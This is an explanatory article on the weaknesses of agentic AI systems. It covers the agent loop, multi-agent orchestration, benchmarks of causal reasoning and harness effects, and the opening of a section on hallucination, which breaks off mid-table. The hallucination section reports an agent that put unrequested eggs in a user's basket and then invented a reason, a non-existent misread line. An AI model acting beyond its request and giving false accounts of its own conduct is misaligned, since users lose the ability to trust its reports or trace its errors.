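# Known limitations of agentic AI systems

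## What agentic AI systems are and which weaknesses reviews list

Agentic AI systems are programs in which a large language model (an AI that produces text in reply to text) plans a task, uses tools such as web search or a calendar, and works through many steps with little human help. People use them to repair software, answer customers, and gather and compare documents. Most current designs derive from ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and receives the result. Some systems run a single model this way, while others run several that work together.

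Reviews of the field list much the same weaknesses in these systems: a poor grasp of cause and effect, plausible but false statements, trouble with long tasks, friction between agents, unplanned group behaviour, and failures that are hard to trace. The source of each weakness matters because almost any developer can give an agent a new tool or add a second agent to check its work, but few can retrain the underlying model.

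The terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" have no settled definitions. Some writers use "AI agent" for one model with tools and "agentic AI" for a team of agents. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the definitions in use.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The same steps apply when a user asks an agent for a table for six near the office on Friday evening and adds that one guest cannot eat nuts.

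1. The program around the model puts together a prompt, which holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (calendar, web search, booking form) and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request, in this case to read Friday's calendar.
2. The program reads the calendar, finds a meeting that ends at 18:30, and adds this result (the observation) to the end of the prompt. Then it sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
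3. The next reply is a search for restaurants within walking distance. The program runs the search and appends the list.
4. The model's output now calls up one restaurant's menu, which marks the dishes that contain nuts. The program appends that too.
5. A further reply fills in the booking form for six people at 19:00, and the booking site returns a confirmation number. On the last call the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

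The trajectory is the full record of the run, with every message, action and result in order. The model only turns text into text, and the program does the reading, searching and booking. If the booking site had returned an error, the model could still have written "your table is booked", and nothing in the bare loop would have checked that sentence against the error. Researchers call a plausible false statement like this a hallucination, whether it is about the world, a tool's output or the agent's own actions.

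The prompt also serves as the agent's working memory, and its size is limited by the model's context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. Bolin points out that an agent might fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process called compaction. If the nut allergy is left out of that list, every later call proceeds without it. Many agents also keep longer-term memory in files or databases that the program can search.

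*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and *h* is the harness, the program around it. The harness consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. At each step *t*, *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that form the model's context, *c<sub>t</sub>*. The model samples a response from the probability distribution π<sub>*m*</sub>(· | *c<sub>t</sub>*). *U* carries out the response and updates the state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and *T* decides whether to stop. The cycle repeats while *T*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) = 0. The harness calls the model once per cycle, apart from any extra calls that *U* makes, for instance to summarise the history. Because the response is sampled, the same context can lead to different actions.

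### Several agents under an orchestrator

A multi-agent system divides a task among several such loops, which exchange messages or share memory. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the work and combines the results. This might make sense for planning a two-day meeting of sixty people, where one agent could look for venues while another compares trains and a third finds a caterer, but it would be wasteful for booking a table for six. Each agent would have its own prompt and context window, so the catering agent would have the information about the nut allergy only if the orchestrator had included it in the instructions.

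*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a system in which a lead agent directs several subagents. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It then starts subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. On an internal research test, the system outperformed a single agent running on the same model as the lead agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system could split this task among subagents, while the single agent searched in sequence and failed to find the answer.

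It is less clear how much of that gain comes from teamwork. Anthropic attributes most of it to token use. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on a public test of web browsing, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The engineers also found that the orchestrator could give subagents poor instructions, a problem that single agents don't have. When the orchestrator told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

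### The 2025 catalogue

A May 2025 review divides the weaknesses into two groups, those of single agents and those of teams of agents, and gives a mechanism for each.

The first weakness listed for single agents is poor causal understanding. A language model learns from text which things tend to occur together, but the reviewers argue that this does not teach it which causes which. For example, an agent that knew only that illness and hospital visits occur together could not tell which one causes the other. It also could not work out the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable to see what happens to the rest. The reviewers expect such an agent to fail when conditions change, such as a navigation agent that works well in city traffic but not in snow.

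The second item covers the flaws an agent inherits from its model: hallucination, sensitivity to small changes in wording, biases, and knowledge that stops at the date of training. The third is incomplete autonomy. Agents rely on prompts and planning rules written by people, and the reviewers think agents seldom set their own tasks, monitor their own progress or correct their own mistakes. The last is weak long-horizon planning and recovery, which the review attributes to each model call starting from the prompt alone. An agent can keep track of a long task only if the surrounding program stores what has happened so far. Otherwise it may repeat the same query endlessly or continue from a step that failed.

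On this account, teams of agents make the causal problem worse because each agent's actions change the conditions under which the others work, and an agent with no model of cause and effect cannot anticipate those changes. A likely result is an error cascade, in which later agents take one wrong output as true and build on it. For example, if a checking agent approves a false statement, the agent that writes the summary will repeat it. Coordination bottlenecks arise because agents lack a shared understanding of the goal, communicate in ambiguous everyday language, and compete for the same computing resources.

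Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of agents and is absent when each runs alone. The reviewers mean endless planning loops, deadlocks and contradictory actions. The fourth weakness on the list for teams of agents is that they are hard to scale and debug. Every extra agent adds messages and overhead, and an engineer looking for the cause of a failure has to work back through nested layers of exchanges, tool calls and memory updates. The review also lists security, because one compromised agent can corrupt the others, and governance, because it is hard to say who is responsible for a joint result.

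These weaknesses are better read as hypotheses than as findings, because the reviewers argue mostly from earlier literature and from imagined cases like the snowbound navigator. They describe the systems of 2025 and note that no study had yet examined agents built on specialised reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Later work gives some support to parts of the list. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which includes a survey of practitioners, one respondent blames coordination for the biggest problems in multi-agent systems, and another complains that the intermediate steps are hard to see. These two remarks don't show how often either problem occurs.

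### A second list, from measured failures

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) instead built its list from the errors named in 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, which covered 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It merged more than sixty categories of error into six clusters. The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Weakness | The 2025 review | Albayaydh and colleagues |
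|---|---|---|
| Causal understanding | Yes, for single agents and teams | No cluster |
| Hallucination | Yes, inherited from the model | Partly, within tool-call errors |
| Incomplete autonomy | Yes | No cluster |
| Tool-call errors | No separate item | Yes |
| Planning under several constraints | Within long-horizon planning | Yes |
| Long tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent behaviour | Yes | No cluster |
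| Scaling and debugging | Yes | No cluster |
| Safety and security | Yes | Yes |
| Validity of the measurements | No separate item | Yes |

Tool-call errors are the most mundane weakness listed, and are easy to miss when thinking about agents in the abstract. ToolScan, a benchmark included in the synthesis, sorts them into seven types, including wrong argument values, repeated calls and calls to functions that do not exist. In the restaurant example, a booking for five would be such an error, even if every earlier step had gone well. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best models now handle single calls well but do much worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns.

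The planning weaknesses they list reflect a related observation that an agent able to handle each part of a task may still fail the whole task. On TravelPlanner, a test that asks for itineraries that meet many conditions at once, GPT-4 often met individual conditions, but only 0.6% of its final plans met them all.

The newer list omits causal understanding, but this is weak evidence that agents have mastered it. Albayaydh and colleagues searched five areas (tool use, web navigation, planning, coordination together with long tasks, and safety), and causal reasoning was not among them. They also included only papers with a quantitative error analysis, a taxonomy based on annotated runs, or an audit of an existing benchmark, so they were unlikely to include a weakness that nobody had yet turned into a benchmark. Even coordination, which they did include, is the main subject of only two of the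 27 papers. Their synthesis is a narrative review, and they reproduced none of the experiments.

### Architecture, training and evaluation

An agent's score can change because of its architecture, its training, or its evaluation. Architecture is everything developers arrange around the model, including prompts, memory, tools, checks, and the number and roles of the agents. ("Harness" and "scaffold" mean roughly the same thing.) Training changes the model itself by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. Evaluation is the choice of tasks and the rules for scoring them, and changing it can change the score even when the agent stays the same. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a software-repair agent whose success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after auditors removed tasks with leaked solutions or weak tests.

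Nearly all the review's remedies are changes to the system's architecture. Against hallucination, it proposes retrieval, where the program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Tools would supply current facts and exact calculation, and stores of past events and general knowledge would keep long tasks on course. For the causal problem, it suggests explicit causal models or simulations that an agent can consult before it acts. Role specialisation would split the work among agents such as a planner and a checker, with an orchestrator to contain mistakes. This last proposal is in some tension with the review's warning that mistakes cascade through teams of agents, though both may be true of different designs.

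Researchers separate the effects of architecture and model by holding one fixed and varying the other on the same tasks. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, running every task four times. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts, the model MiniMax M3 scored 12.67 out of 100 in one harness and 87.00 in another, Codex CLI. But on a set of software repairs, the same model scored lower in Codex CLI (30.56) than in another harness, OpenCode (62.78).

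Whole harnesses differ in dozens of ways at once, so a comparison like this cannot show which part did the work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added parts one at a time to a minimal harness and tested two strong models on 200 tasks that required rebuilding a program from scratch. The results, in percentage points, bear directly on the review's remedies:

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
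|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents with roles specific to the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All additions together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents with generic roles, such as "architecture design", also lowered both models' scores. So role specialisation helped when the roles fitted the task. One form of memory management did harm, probably because it discarded details the model needed later.

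A better model can also make elaborate architecture less necessary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that on software-repair tasks the older model GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about a hundred lines of code and 77.6% with a far richer one. Hu and colleagues also found that the choice of harness made less difference with stronger models on repair tasks, but on more open-ended work only the stronger models gained reliably from a complex harness.

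To count as a weakness that architecture alone cannot fix, a failure would have to persist when a developer keeps the same model but rearranges the memory, tools, checks and agents in ways that ought to help. It would also have to shrink when the developer retrains or replaces the model without changing the architecture.

Both parts of that test are harder to meet than they look. A failed search for a remedy is weak evidence that none exists. If Zhang and colleagues had left out Codex CLI, the best score for MiniMax M3 on LOCA-Bench would have been 24.00, and readers might well have concluded that the model could not plan over long contexts. A remedy can also work by moving part of the task out of the model. On TravelPlanner, stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%, while the best combination of models with external programs that check a plan against formal rules reached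 about 65%. That is good enough for someone who only wants an itinerary, but it works only if the conditions can be written as rules, which is easy for a budget or a nut allergy and harder for "somewhere my parents would like".

Retraining may not fully close the gap between how well agents perform on parts of a task and on the whole task. Albayaydh and colleagues leave open whether this gap comes from current training objectives or from the way language models produce text, one token after another. If the objectives are the cause, training that rewards success on the whole task should narrow the gap. If the cause is token-by-token generation, more training of the same kind of model would not be enough. They also raise the possibility that some of the gap comes from the benchmarks, which may give no credit for a near miss.

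## Causal understanding: agents asked to find out why a system is failing

Several research groups have tested the 2025 review's first claim, that agents understand cause and effect poorly, by giving agents a system to experiment on.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose a grower notices that tomato plants with cool leaves yield more than plants with warm leaves. This observed pattern is an association, which statisticians write as P(yield | cool leaves). Cooling the leaves is an intervention, and the yield that follows is written as P(yield | do(cool leaves)), which can be quite different. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened, such as what a plant that had warm leaves and yielded 600 grams last week would have yielded if its leaves had been cool.

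Suppose also that the grower planted half the crop early and half late. Early plants yield 800 grams a week and late plants 600, whatever the temperature of their leaves. 80% of the early plants have cool leaves, but only 20% of the late ones do. Plants with cool leaves then average 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 600 = 760 grams, while plants with warm leaves average 640. But cooling every plant would leave the overall average at 700. The planting date is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. The plant that yielded 600 grams must be a late one, so it would have yielded 600 grams with cool leaves too.

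An agent with only the grower's records could not tell whether cooling helps unless the records included the planting date. It could find out by cooling some plants chosen at random.

### A failing greenhouse and fifteen experiments

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave agents this sort of problem on a larger scale. In the part of their benchmark called ACED-REPAIR, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre, clinical ward or similar system has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments in which to find the cause and recommend a fix. (Finding the fault in an agent's own run is a separate problem.)

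Each simulated world has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, which the researchers call levers, act on the hidden cause of the problem. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and units of measurement are realistic, but the program that builds the worlds assigns these roles at random, so what a model has read about greenhouses, for example, is little help. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls to any values on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code on the data it has collected.

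The agent never sees the true objective, only a reported outcome that usually tracks it. If *U*(*a*) is the average value of the true objective after intervention *a*, the score of a recommended fix is the share of the possible improvement that it recovers:

*B*(*a*) = max(0, (*U*(*a*) − *U*(none)) / (*U*(best) − *U*(none)))

Here "none" means leaving the system alone, and "best" is the best fix that a search with full access to the simulation can find. A harmful fix scores 0, and a fix passes if it scores 0.9 or above. For a world to count as accepted, the agent must also explain the mechanism well enough. It has to name a signal that marks the hidden cause, identify the misleading correlates, and give the direction of each lever's effect.

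In one of the greenhouses, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, but the best setting is 25.6. This causes a hidden nutrient problem, which leads through further hidden stages to leaf damage. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with yield only because of a hidden difference between planting cohorts, as in the tomato example. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If yield stands in for the true objective, a treatment that raised it to 900 would score (900 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.6 and fail, because passing requires a yield of about 1,005.

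This greenhouse has the "instrument only" structure, one of nine in the benchmark. In another, the "confounded reversal", the correlation in the records is the opposite of a control's true effect. For example, staff might have turned up a helpful control mainly on the units in trouble, so that high settings went with low output. An agent that trusted the records would turn the control down and make things worse.

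The table shows the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix passed. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are averages of three runs on 54 worlds. Those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 come from one run on 540 worlds.

| Structure | What the fix requires | Astra | Sol | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument only | Find the one setting that reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
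| Surrogate trap | Ignore a control that improves only the reported outcome | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | Find a middle dose | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Confounded chain | Change the upstream setting, not a mere correlate | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Synergy pair | Combine two controls that act mainly together | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Selection | Compare interventions, because the records are filtered | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounded reversal | Move a control against the direction the records suggest | 56 | 39 | 38 |
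| Competing causes | Fix two independent causes | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden subtype | Treat only one subgroup, and fix a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the explanation included, Astra's acceptance rate was 43%, Sol's 32% and Opus's 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models (which anyone can download) stayed below 4%.

These results suggest that agents have some ability to reason about causes. A program that picked controls and doses at random fixed 13% of worlds, while Astra fixed 53% overall and most of the worlds with a single cause. Agents did worse in the bottom two rows, where Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. When two causes each explained part of the loss, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Opus produced exactly the right rule for the subgroups but left out the fix for the other cause. Astra and Sol solved at least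 half of the synergy pairs, so combining controls is not in itself the obstacle. Instead, the agents seem to have stopped once they found one cause that made a difference.

### Where the investigations stop

Because the simulation can grade every experiment as if it were a final answer, Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. This table shows the percentage of worlds in which selected models reached each stage on their first run. Sol did unusually well on that run, so its 43% is above its average.

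| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
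| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The models failed at different points. Astra and Sol nearly always found a lever and which direction helped, but their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus often never tested a lever by itself, so it could not attribute the result to that lever. Gemini found the helpful direction in more than half of the worlds but then almost never reached a working fix.

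Agents that had run a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. An engineer who took over from the agent would therefore often have a repaired system and a wrong explanation of why it broke.

### Questions that name the comparison

In the benchmark's other part, ACED-QUERY, each question specifies what the agent should compare. Nine of 17 models, with at least one agent design, correctly answered at least 96% of the easier questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. Models that guessed without data got about half right. The harder tasks require finding every cause of an outcome, or a treatment that meets certain conditions. The best scores on these were between 90% and 94%, and Gemini, which had repaired almost nothing, reached 90%.

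So agents can collect and interpret evidence about causes when someone else has framed the question. This suggests a narrower version of the review's claim, that agents are weak at choosing what to test and at combining several findings. An agent will probably answer "does irrigation frequency affect yield?" much better than "why has the yield fallen?"

However, ACED-QUERY and ACED-REPAIR differ in other ways that could contribute to the contrast. ACED-QUERY has no hidden variables, and its variables take a few named values, whereas ACED-REPAIR requires the right dose. An empty list is also the right answer to seven of the ten questions that ask for a list, which rewards caution. Chen and colleagues accept that further controlled experiments are needed to distinguish failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

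The program around the model affected scores here too. Astra answered 94% of the easier questions correctly when it could write code in a single loop. Its score fell to 62% when the program split planning, analysis, interpretation and experiment design into separate stages. Claude Haiku 5.5 got a perfect score with the same split.

### What memory, scripts and checks changed

Under the standard rules of ACED-REPAIR, the agent sees only the latest result and its own notes at each turn, although it can still run code on the earlier data. With the full conversation instead, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% on its first run to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Opus's rate of finding working fixes rose by 13 percentage points, but it explained hardly any more of them. Sol and Haiku did not improve reliably. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's acceptance rate from 17%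 to 30%. Some of what looks like poor causal reasoning is therefore poor record-keeping or too few experiments, and a developer can change both without modifying the model.

A simple script did almost as well as the best agent. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. With the same budget of 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus.

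The script has the advantages of keeping every measurement in memory and not having to read a situation report. However, it states the mechanism poorly and fixed none of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. It has nothing resembling an understanding of greenhouses, so an agent's success on most of the single-cause worlds is weak evidence of deep causal understanding. The script's performance is also a reason to give agents such a script as a tool, though the researchers did not test this.

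Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CausaLab* that a simple check can help. Their agents study an imaginary crystal in a simulated laboratory. Each agent sees earlier measurements, changes properties such as radiation, and observes the effects on the other properties. It then predicts the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same hidden equations, and states which properties affect which. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused.

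Having the agent check its theory against the data it already had raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. That is only six more successes in 50 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is a plausible reason for it. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, an article from the same project, reports that final theories matched the agent's own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% of the time in failed runs.

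In the crystal tasks, better predictions did not always come with better causal explanations. With six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tasks, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented links. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80. Giving GPT-5-mini a ready-made set of good experiments improved its predictions but made its graphs worse.

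Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with *CausalGame*, a benchmark of 14 games that contain statistical traps, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In one game, the agent designs drones using an archive that covers only drones that survived, which makes armour on the antenna look beneficial. One agent tested the default design again as a control and found that only 40% survived, rather than the 100% the archive implied. It then removed the antenna's armour. A drone with a dead antenna emits no signal for the enemy to detect, and 926 of 1,000 drones survived the final test. In a variant of the game, another agent trusted the archive and never tried light armour on the antenna, and only 344 of its drones survived.

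The project page and the paper give different figures. The page lists 29 models, with a best average survival rate of 70.9% against an optimum of about 80%, and reports the beginnings of causal reasoning in 3.5% of sessions. The paper covers 30 agents, with a best rate of 68.0% against optima of 78% to 85%, and credits causal reasoning in 5% to 7% of sessions. On both sets of figures, the best agents came much closer to a good design than to a good explanation. Extra reasoning did not consistently help, while the OpenCode harness added 6.9% on average for the stronger models.

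### Adults and models at the same machine

Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults and six language models the same puzzle. A machine responds to certain objects, called "nexioms", in a set of four. Under one rule any nexiom switches the machine on, and under the other it needs all of them at once. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 hypotheses. A test that cuts the number of surviving hypotheses from *N* to *M* yields log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*M*) bits of information, so five perfect tests, each halving the number, would leave one hypothesis.

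The rule that requires all the nexioms is harder, because a successful test of two objects together does not show whether one alone would have been enough. Of the 51 adults who faced this rule and chose their own tests, 34 found both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials, and the other five models each succeeded in 1 to 15. Under the easier rule, the adults succeeded in 48 of 51 cases and GPT-5 in all 24.

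Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the top human explorers, but they define that group as participants with perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it. The average participant is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5, now an old model, did better. This result counts against the idea that language models in general lack some basic ability to learn from interventions. We can infer less from it about ACED-REPAIR, which has far more possibilities and no human scores.

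People also learned more from their own experiments. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded. Reasoning badly from experiments chosen by others is therefore not a weakness unique to AI agents.

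### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of changes, however many correlations it has seen. The paper measures performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected result falls short of the best possible. If an agent's regret stays below some bound δ under every intervention in a large class, then for almost all decision problems of the kind the paper considers, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For small δ the errors in the model grow in proportion to δ, and at zero regret the model is exact.

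The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the chance of illness is above one half. An experimenter makes the patient ill with probability *q*, and otherwise exposes the patient to a toxin that causes the illness with an unknown probability *r*. The overall chance of illness is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. If the doctor, knowing *q*, begins to treat at *q* = 0.375, then *r* must be (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. The experimenter can therefore calculate *r* from the doctor's decisions, even if the doctor has never explicitly estimated it.

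The theorem makes causal knowledge a condition of robustness, but it does not show that language models lack such knowledge. An agent that copes badly with a change may still have a causal model and plan badly. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment in ways that affect the outcome. This excludes agents that repair greenhouses or book tables, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to them.

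*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do alter their surroundings. It proves that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals with many successive steps must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do. For a transition with probability *P*, the model recovered from the agent's behaviour estimates *P* with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))), where *n* is the number of steps and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an ideal agent that can handle 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe in full.

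A model of this kind can still leave out causal facts. If two variables change together at each step, the model can predict both without representing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. For example, an agent's record on long and varied tasks in one company's software is poor evidence of how well the agent would perform after the company changed that software.

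### A claimed barrier in training

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that language models are unreliable at working out causal graphs from statistical evidence because of how they learn. They consider three methods: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, more of the same training would never make a model reliable at this task.

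Roy and Parbhoo treat the model's score for an answer as a weighted sum of features of the text, with a limit *B* on the overall size of the weights. Two inputs with almost the same features must then have similar scores, differing by at most *B*κ√(2δ), where κ limits the size of the features and δ measures how far the two inputs are from identical. Descriptions of two similar causal graphs with *d* variables may differ in only a few words, and Roy and Parbhoo show that δ then shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*<sup>2</sup>. With *B*κ equal to 1, a fall in δ from 0.02 to 0.0002 would cut the largest possible difference in scores from 0.2 to 0.02. The weights would have to grow without limit to keep the two answers' scores apart as graphs grow.

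The inequality is sound, but it holds only in the "lazy" regime, where training changes the weights so little that the features stay almost fixed. A model in this regime cannot learn a new feature that would make a small but crucial difference in wording stand out. The theorem does not cover models whose features change in training, which can learn such a feature. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Whether the barrier is intrinsic to language models therefore depends on how close their training comes to the lazy regime in practice.

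The main example has a different problem. It compares a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, with a fork, in which B causes both A and C. In both graphs, all three variables are correlated, and A and C become independent once B is known. No language model, statistical algorithm or person with unlimited time could therefore tell the graphs apart from observational data alone. Roy and Parbhoo write at one point that the two are not equivalent in this sense, but elsewhere in the paper they treat them as equivalent. They also say that the chain and the fork require opposite answers. But the benchmark counts a causal claim as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the evidence, so identical evidence must give identical answers. The example therefore shows a limit of observational data, whereas the theorem needs pairs of graphs whose statistics differ slightly.

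The experiments do not settle the question either. On the original benchmark, with up to six variables, a fine-tuned model scored 92.0 out of 100 and Roy and Parbhoo's proposed method scored 93.2. On their extended version, with 7 to 24 variables, a fine-tuned model got 52.2% right and their method got 86.0%. But the correct answer to every question in the extended version is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100%. The fine-tuned model was also small, with 355 million parameters.

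The method is still of interest because it changes only the architecture. The model proposes several candidate graphs, and a separate program asks it simple questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A to a new value, and uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. On the original benchmark, this raised the score of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34.2 to 93.2 without any training. These "interventions" are only questions to the same model about the same text, so they cannot supply evidence that the text lacks. The higher score does show that a model can fail a large causal question while answering many of the smaller ones correctly.

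### When conditions change

An agent that relies on associations can perform well as long as the system doesn't change. GPT-5.2's 92% accuracy with the crystals would look excellent to an operator, who couldn't tell from that figure that the agent had the wrong causal graph. Problems would start when somebody changed the system, and an agent that acts on its own recommendation may make that change itself.

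Even trying the recommendation may not expose the error. In ACED-REPAIR's surrogate traps, one control improves the reported outcome but not the true objective, and the three best models failed to repair about a quarter of these worlds. In a real plant, an operator who watched only the reported outcome might think such a failed repair had worked. The hardest decisions in *ACED*'s question-answering part involved side effects, where the agent had to improve one outcome without harming another. Across all 17 models, agents got only 45% to 55% of these right, depending on the design.

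*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a machine much like the nexiom detector, except that its rule changed without notice after a few successes. The plain agent gave the right final answer in 87.3% of 110 runs. A version with a fixed plan of investigation scored 77.3%. A version with both the plan and monitors that checked for signs of a changed rule scored 89.1%, two more correct runs than the plain agent.

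In 12 of its 14 failures, the plain agent answered straight after the switch, before running any tests under the new rule. When it kept testing, it was right 97.5% of the time. The fixed plan alone made these early answers more common, with 24 in 110 runs, and adding the monitors cut them to 10. In two other versions of the task, where the order of the objects mattered or the machine responded at random, the agent with monitors did not reliably beat the plain one. The designers had also written the monitors with these particular kinds of change in mind, which is harder to do for a hospital or a power grid.

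Operators can at least require an agent to keep testing after it thinks it has the answer, and to try a fix on a small part of the system before applying it everywhere. Agents went on to recommend 95% of working fixes, which suggests they would make good use of a successful trial. But the trial has to measure what the operator cares about, and someone has to repeat it when conditions change.

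## Hallucination in agents: how false statements enter a run and why they persist

In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith reported that an AI agent had got him 72 eggs he never asked for. Working from a photo of his shopping list, the agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online basket. Landymore (2026) describes the exchange that followed in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. The agent first wrote, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." Then it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. When Smith pointed out that his list had no line for eggs, the agent replied that it had added them without any reason.

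Smith shared only a screenshot, so we can't tell how the eggs got into the order, but a false statement during the run could have led to the delivery. Suppose the model turned the photo into a written list and included eggs by mistake. Its next reply would be a tool call to add eggs, which the shop's website would carry out correctly, returning a basket with eggs in it. From then on, the prompt would contain the true statement that there are eggs in the basket, and nothing in the loop would check the basket against the photo.

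The remark about a misread line was a second false statement, this time about the agent's own conduct. The model had no record of a reason, so it produced a plausible one. Asking an agent why it did something is therefore a poor way to find out where a mistake began.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its first false step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks (ready-made programs for building agents). The runs averaged 7.6 steps and covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong result.

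For each of these runs, annotators looked for the step responsible for the failure. Let *y*(τ) be the result of trajectory τ, and let *y*(τ<sup>(*t*)</sup>) be the result if someone had corrected step *t* and let the agent carry on. The responsible step is the earliest *t* for which *y*(τ) is wrong and *y*(τ<sup>(*t*)</sup>) is right. The annotators judged this counterfactual by reading the trajectory and tracing the error backwards. They agreed on the step 77.9% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

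The table lists the five kinds of hallucination with an example of each. The last column shows how often the best of 13 language models found the responsible step when it read the whole trajectory.

| Kind | Runs | Example | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | The plan names a publisher before the agent has looked anything up | 31.3 |
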